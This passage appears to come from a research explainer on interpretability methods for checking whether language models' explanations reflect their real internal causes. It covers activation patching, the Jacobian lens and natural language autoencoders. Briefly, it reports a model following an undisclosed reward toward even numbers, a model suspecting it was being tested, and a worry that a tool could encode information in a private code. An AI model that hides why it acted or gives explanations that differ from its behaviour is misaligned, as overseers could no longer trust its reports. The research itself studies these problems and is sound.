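Researchers can also copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. If the explanation changes, the copied activations may have carried the cue. But inserting almost any outside values into a running model will change something, so the control uses activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option. Copies with the original cue moved the explanation by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's scale, and copies with the other cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which wrong option the expert had named. An earlier attempt failed because its comparison prompt left out the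 expert's sentence. This shifted all the later tokens to new positions, and the mismatch alone produced an effect of about the expected size.

The remaining approach is to read the information out of the activations. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations $h_{i,x}$ for question $i$, when the expert names option $x$, as

$$h_{i,x} = \alpha_i + \beta_x + \varepsilon_{i,x}$$

where $\alpha_i$ comes from the question, $\beta_x$ from the named option, and $\varepsilon_{i,x}$ is whatever is left over. Subtracting the activations for two versions of the same question removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves mainly the difference between two options, which gives a direction in the activations. On questions that had played no part in the fitting, these directions accounted for about 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences.

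That is an excellent score, but it shows only that the activations contain the expert's choice, which they were almost certain to do because the sentence is in the prompt. To test whether the model used this information, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. Some edits erased the component along the fitted direction. Others replaced it with the value it would have had if the expert had named a different option. The answer in the text stayed the same. Eftekharizadeh then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted at the start of the explanation, as a share of the shift caused by changing the expert's sentence itself.

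### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Any edit may have some effect, so this test also needs a control. A common choice is a random direction with the same general statistics as the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, then fitting a direction in the same way. To pass, the direction fitted to the real labels had to have a detectable effect, and each control had to reproduce less than half of it, with 95% confidence.

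| Model | Shift in answers caused by the cue | Fit of the direction (R²) | Largest effect on the explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 0.938 | None detected | Nothing for a control to reproduce |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 0.972 | 0.01% | Detectable but negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.955 | 0.28% | Scrambled direction reproduced most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 0.941 | 0.05% | Passed, with unequal edits |

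Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest effect in the study, and the effect exceeded that of the random direction in all three repetitions. But the scrambled direction, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Many researchers would have taken the comparison with the random direction alone as evidence that the explanation used the cue. The scrambled direction plausibly had such a large effect because the procedure built it from the same differences between activations, so it still pointed along a sensitive part of the model's internal state. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit does not explain the result.

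In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the fitted component passed the test in all three repetitions. But the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and about twelve times as large as the random one, and a larger edit might have a larger effect whatever its content. The model was also always explaining answer C, so changing the expert's choice to D made the expert disagree with that answer. The edit may therefore have changed the model's representation of whether the expert agreed, rather than of which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both problems, and leaves the criterion unchanged.

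Results from the same model show why it matters to fix the rules in advance. On an earlier batch of questions, erasing the direction had a small but statistically clear effect and neither control did, but the effect disappeared on the final batch.

### Not established is different from absent

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the study did not establish that the explanations used the cue. This does not prove that they ignored it, because each edit changed only one direction at one position in one layer. If the model stores the cue across several positions, or in a form that no single direction captures, these edits would miss it.

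The choice of layer was also unfavourable. Eftekharizadeh picked the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was the second or third in the models whose layer the paper names. Layers that early still hold something close to the words of the prompt, and the explanation may depend on how later layers represent the cue. Choosing the layer where the edit worked best would have caused a different problem, because searching enough layers will probably produce an apparent effect.

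The edits also left the expert's sentence in the text, so the model could still attend directly to it when writing its explanation. A small effect from editing a single later position is therefore not very surprising. The experiment tested one route from the answer to the explanation without blocking several others.

The study does undermine the usual evidence that a model knows why it answered as it did. A researcher could have presented the 91%, the 0.194 or the R² of 0.955 as such evidence, but with the right control, none of them supported the claim.

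### The Jacobian lens

Eftekharizadeh searched for one piece of information chosen in advance. A more open-ended tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's current state makes it more likely to output, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens and used it to find the "spider" pattern behind the answer 8.

A simpler method, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and treats them as if they came from the last one. That works badly in earlier layers, because the layers in between would have transformed the activations. The Jacobian lens estimates that transformation. For each layer $\ell$, it uses

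$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^\ell)\bigr)$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the activations at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ changes the last layer's activations at the same or a later position $j$. The researchers averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts. $U$ is the table the model normally uses to score tokens, and norm rescales the activations before scoring.

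Averaging makes the list readable. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the "spider" pattern makes the model say "8". In other texts it leads to "web", "bite" or "eight". The average shows the effect these uses share across thousands of contexts, which is to make the word "spider" itself more likely.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the machine learning site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

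### A small part of a concept carries the report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also investigates how much of a model's internal state is available for reports. The researchers made patterns for concepts using the same method as for concept injection. They then split each pattern in two, with one part built from a few of the lens's word directions and the other containing the rest. The first part, which lies in what they call the J-space, typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance.

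Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item, such as soccer with rugby. When they replaced only the J-space part of the pattern, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced only the rest of the pattern, scaled to the same size, the figure was 5%. When they made the swap using the lens's own word directions, it was 88%.

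Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. The remainder could have led later layers to recompute the concept and put it back into reportable form. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed to prevent this, the effect fell to zero.

Editing the part of the model's state that the lens displays changed the answer, so the model's report depended on that part. If the lens were only displaying a choice made elsewhere, the edit would not have changed the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares that alternative to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it.

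This result is partly built into the method, as *J-Space* also points out, because the researchers chose the directions for making a model say particular words. A second experiment is less open to this objection because it measured the effect on a different word from the one swapped. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken middle step, such as "China", changed the final answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers again held the J-space values fixed.

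### Using a property without having its name ready

The lens also showed that a model can use a fact while the word for that fact is missing from its reportable state, which directly affects its explanations. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, the model answered with the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top words. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech instead, the label appeared at three positions in the same passage. A test of verb tense with another passage showed the same pattern.

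Line lengths gave a clearer result because the researchers could edit them. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line at about the right place, with no numbers in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the matching one in the sixties. With this edit, Claude answered 65, but when it continued the text, it still broke the line in the same place. The pattern held across eleven passages.

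In another test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so that task didn't depend on the word even though the word was present.

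Suppose a user asks Claude why it started a new line, and it replies that the line had reached 46 characters. The researchers didn't test this question, but their results suggest that the reply could be true and still come from a different copy of the character count than the one that determined the break. The two copies presumably have a common source, so the reply will usually be right. But if something damaged only one of them, the explanation would no longer match the behaviour, and the user couldn't tell from the reply.

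In the adjective test, the question came before the passage, so the model could form the label while reading. Asking "why?" after the answer adds a further difficulty, because the question can't change the activations at earlier positions. If the label is missing there, the model has to derive it from whatever those positions stored, or from the text.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this to visual illusions, in which people can misjudge an object's size but still reach for it accurately, and to choice-blindness experiments, in which people explain choices they never made. They suspect a similar split between how Claude adds 36 and 59 and how it says it does, but they say the evidence for it in the J-space is still insufficient. A reasonable hypothesis is that Claude can't report the two paths it uses to add, so it can only repeat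 the schoolbook account. Swapping the contents of the two paths and asking Claude about its method would test this.

### Replications and objections

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) calls the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling and reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The replication supports the main idea better than the individual findings. Swapping patterns changed the model's reports only weakly. Tests with multilingual prompts worked, but tests with poetry and multi-step arithmetic did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

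In two-step questions, swapping the middle step "France" for another country might change the answer "Paris" only because the model's pattern for France resembles its pattern for Paris. In Claude, however, swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's layers, so Claude seems to have needed the country before it worked out the capital. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the middle step, so the resemblance could still explain the result. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

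The lens is incomplete even in Claude. It only has directions for concepts that correspond to a single token. When researchers swapped one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, the model gave the answer matching the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test. It is easy to try, since *JLence* reimplements it for four small open models on a single Apple laptop chip.

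The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* makes a harsher criticism. It objects to the method itself and calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. Whether or not that charge is fair, the claims that matter for explanations can be falsified. The swap from Spanish to French could have left the model's report unchanged, or it could have changed the language of the continuation, and either result would have counted against those claims.

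### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words such as "spider" and "legs" still needs interpretation. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce whole paragraphs instead. An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is ordinary text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

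- The verbalizer receives the activations from one position and writes a description of them.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations.

The two train together, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. If $h$ is the original, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

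$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions preserve much but not all of the information in the activations.

A description can get a high score without being true or even readable. The two parts could in principle develop a private code that carries information through odd word choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

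The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", though it might well have pointed to the vodka if a user had asked why it switched languages.

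### False claims in the descriptions

The researchers also looked for patterns in the descriptions' invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The researchers could check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

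On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, as one would expect, since a false claim shouldn't help the reconstructor recover the activations. But the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstruction score improved, so a better score doesn't guarantee more accurate statements.

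These checks only cover claims about the text. When a description attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model, there is no text to compare it with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a second method to confirm that Claude had worked out 491 before the rigged tool returned 492.

### When a language model reads the activations

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions raise the same question as the explanations they are used to check. A description might depend on the activations, come from something learned in training, or be a plausible guess.

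The verbalizer's training gives particular reason to suspect that its explanations reflect learned habits. Before the reconstruction training, it learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer had therefore already learned to produce plausible accounts of a model's thoughts when the reconstruction training began. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

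A verbalizer has one advantage over asking the model directly, which is that it has less to guess from. A model asked whether a conversation was a test can reread the whole conversation and make new inferences, while the verbalizer receives only the activations from a single position and no question. But those activations contain a good deal of information about the text, and the verbalizer may draw conclusions from it that the original model never drew. For example, it may describe a suspicion that the conversation is a test when the original model had no such suspicion.

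Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by pushing Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. On all six sets of test conversations, the descriptions mentioned testing more often after a push towards the pattern and less often after a push away. The descriptions therefore depended on the activations, at least for a deliberate change. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports a similar result with planted concepts. The model could identify only those planted inside the J-space, but an autoencoder could also identify those outside it, with no false reports in four control conditions. If this also holds for natural states, a tool that reads activations could describe causes that the model cannot report.

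Editing a description can provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They then shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random shift had a smaller effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice.

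But beating a random push is weak evidence, because Llama-3.2-3B's fitted direction also beat that kind of control before failing against the scrambled one. A closer control would change an unrelated word in the same description, reconstruct the activations in the same way and push the model by the same amount.
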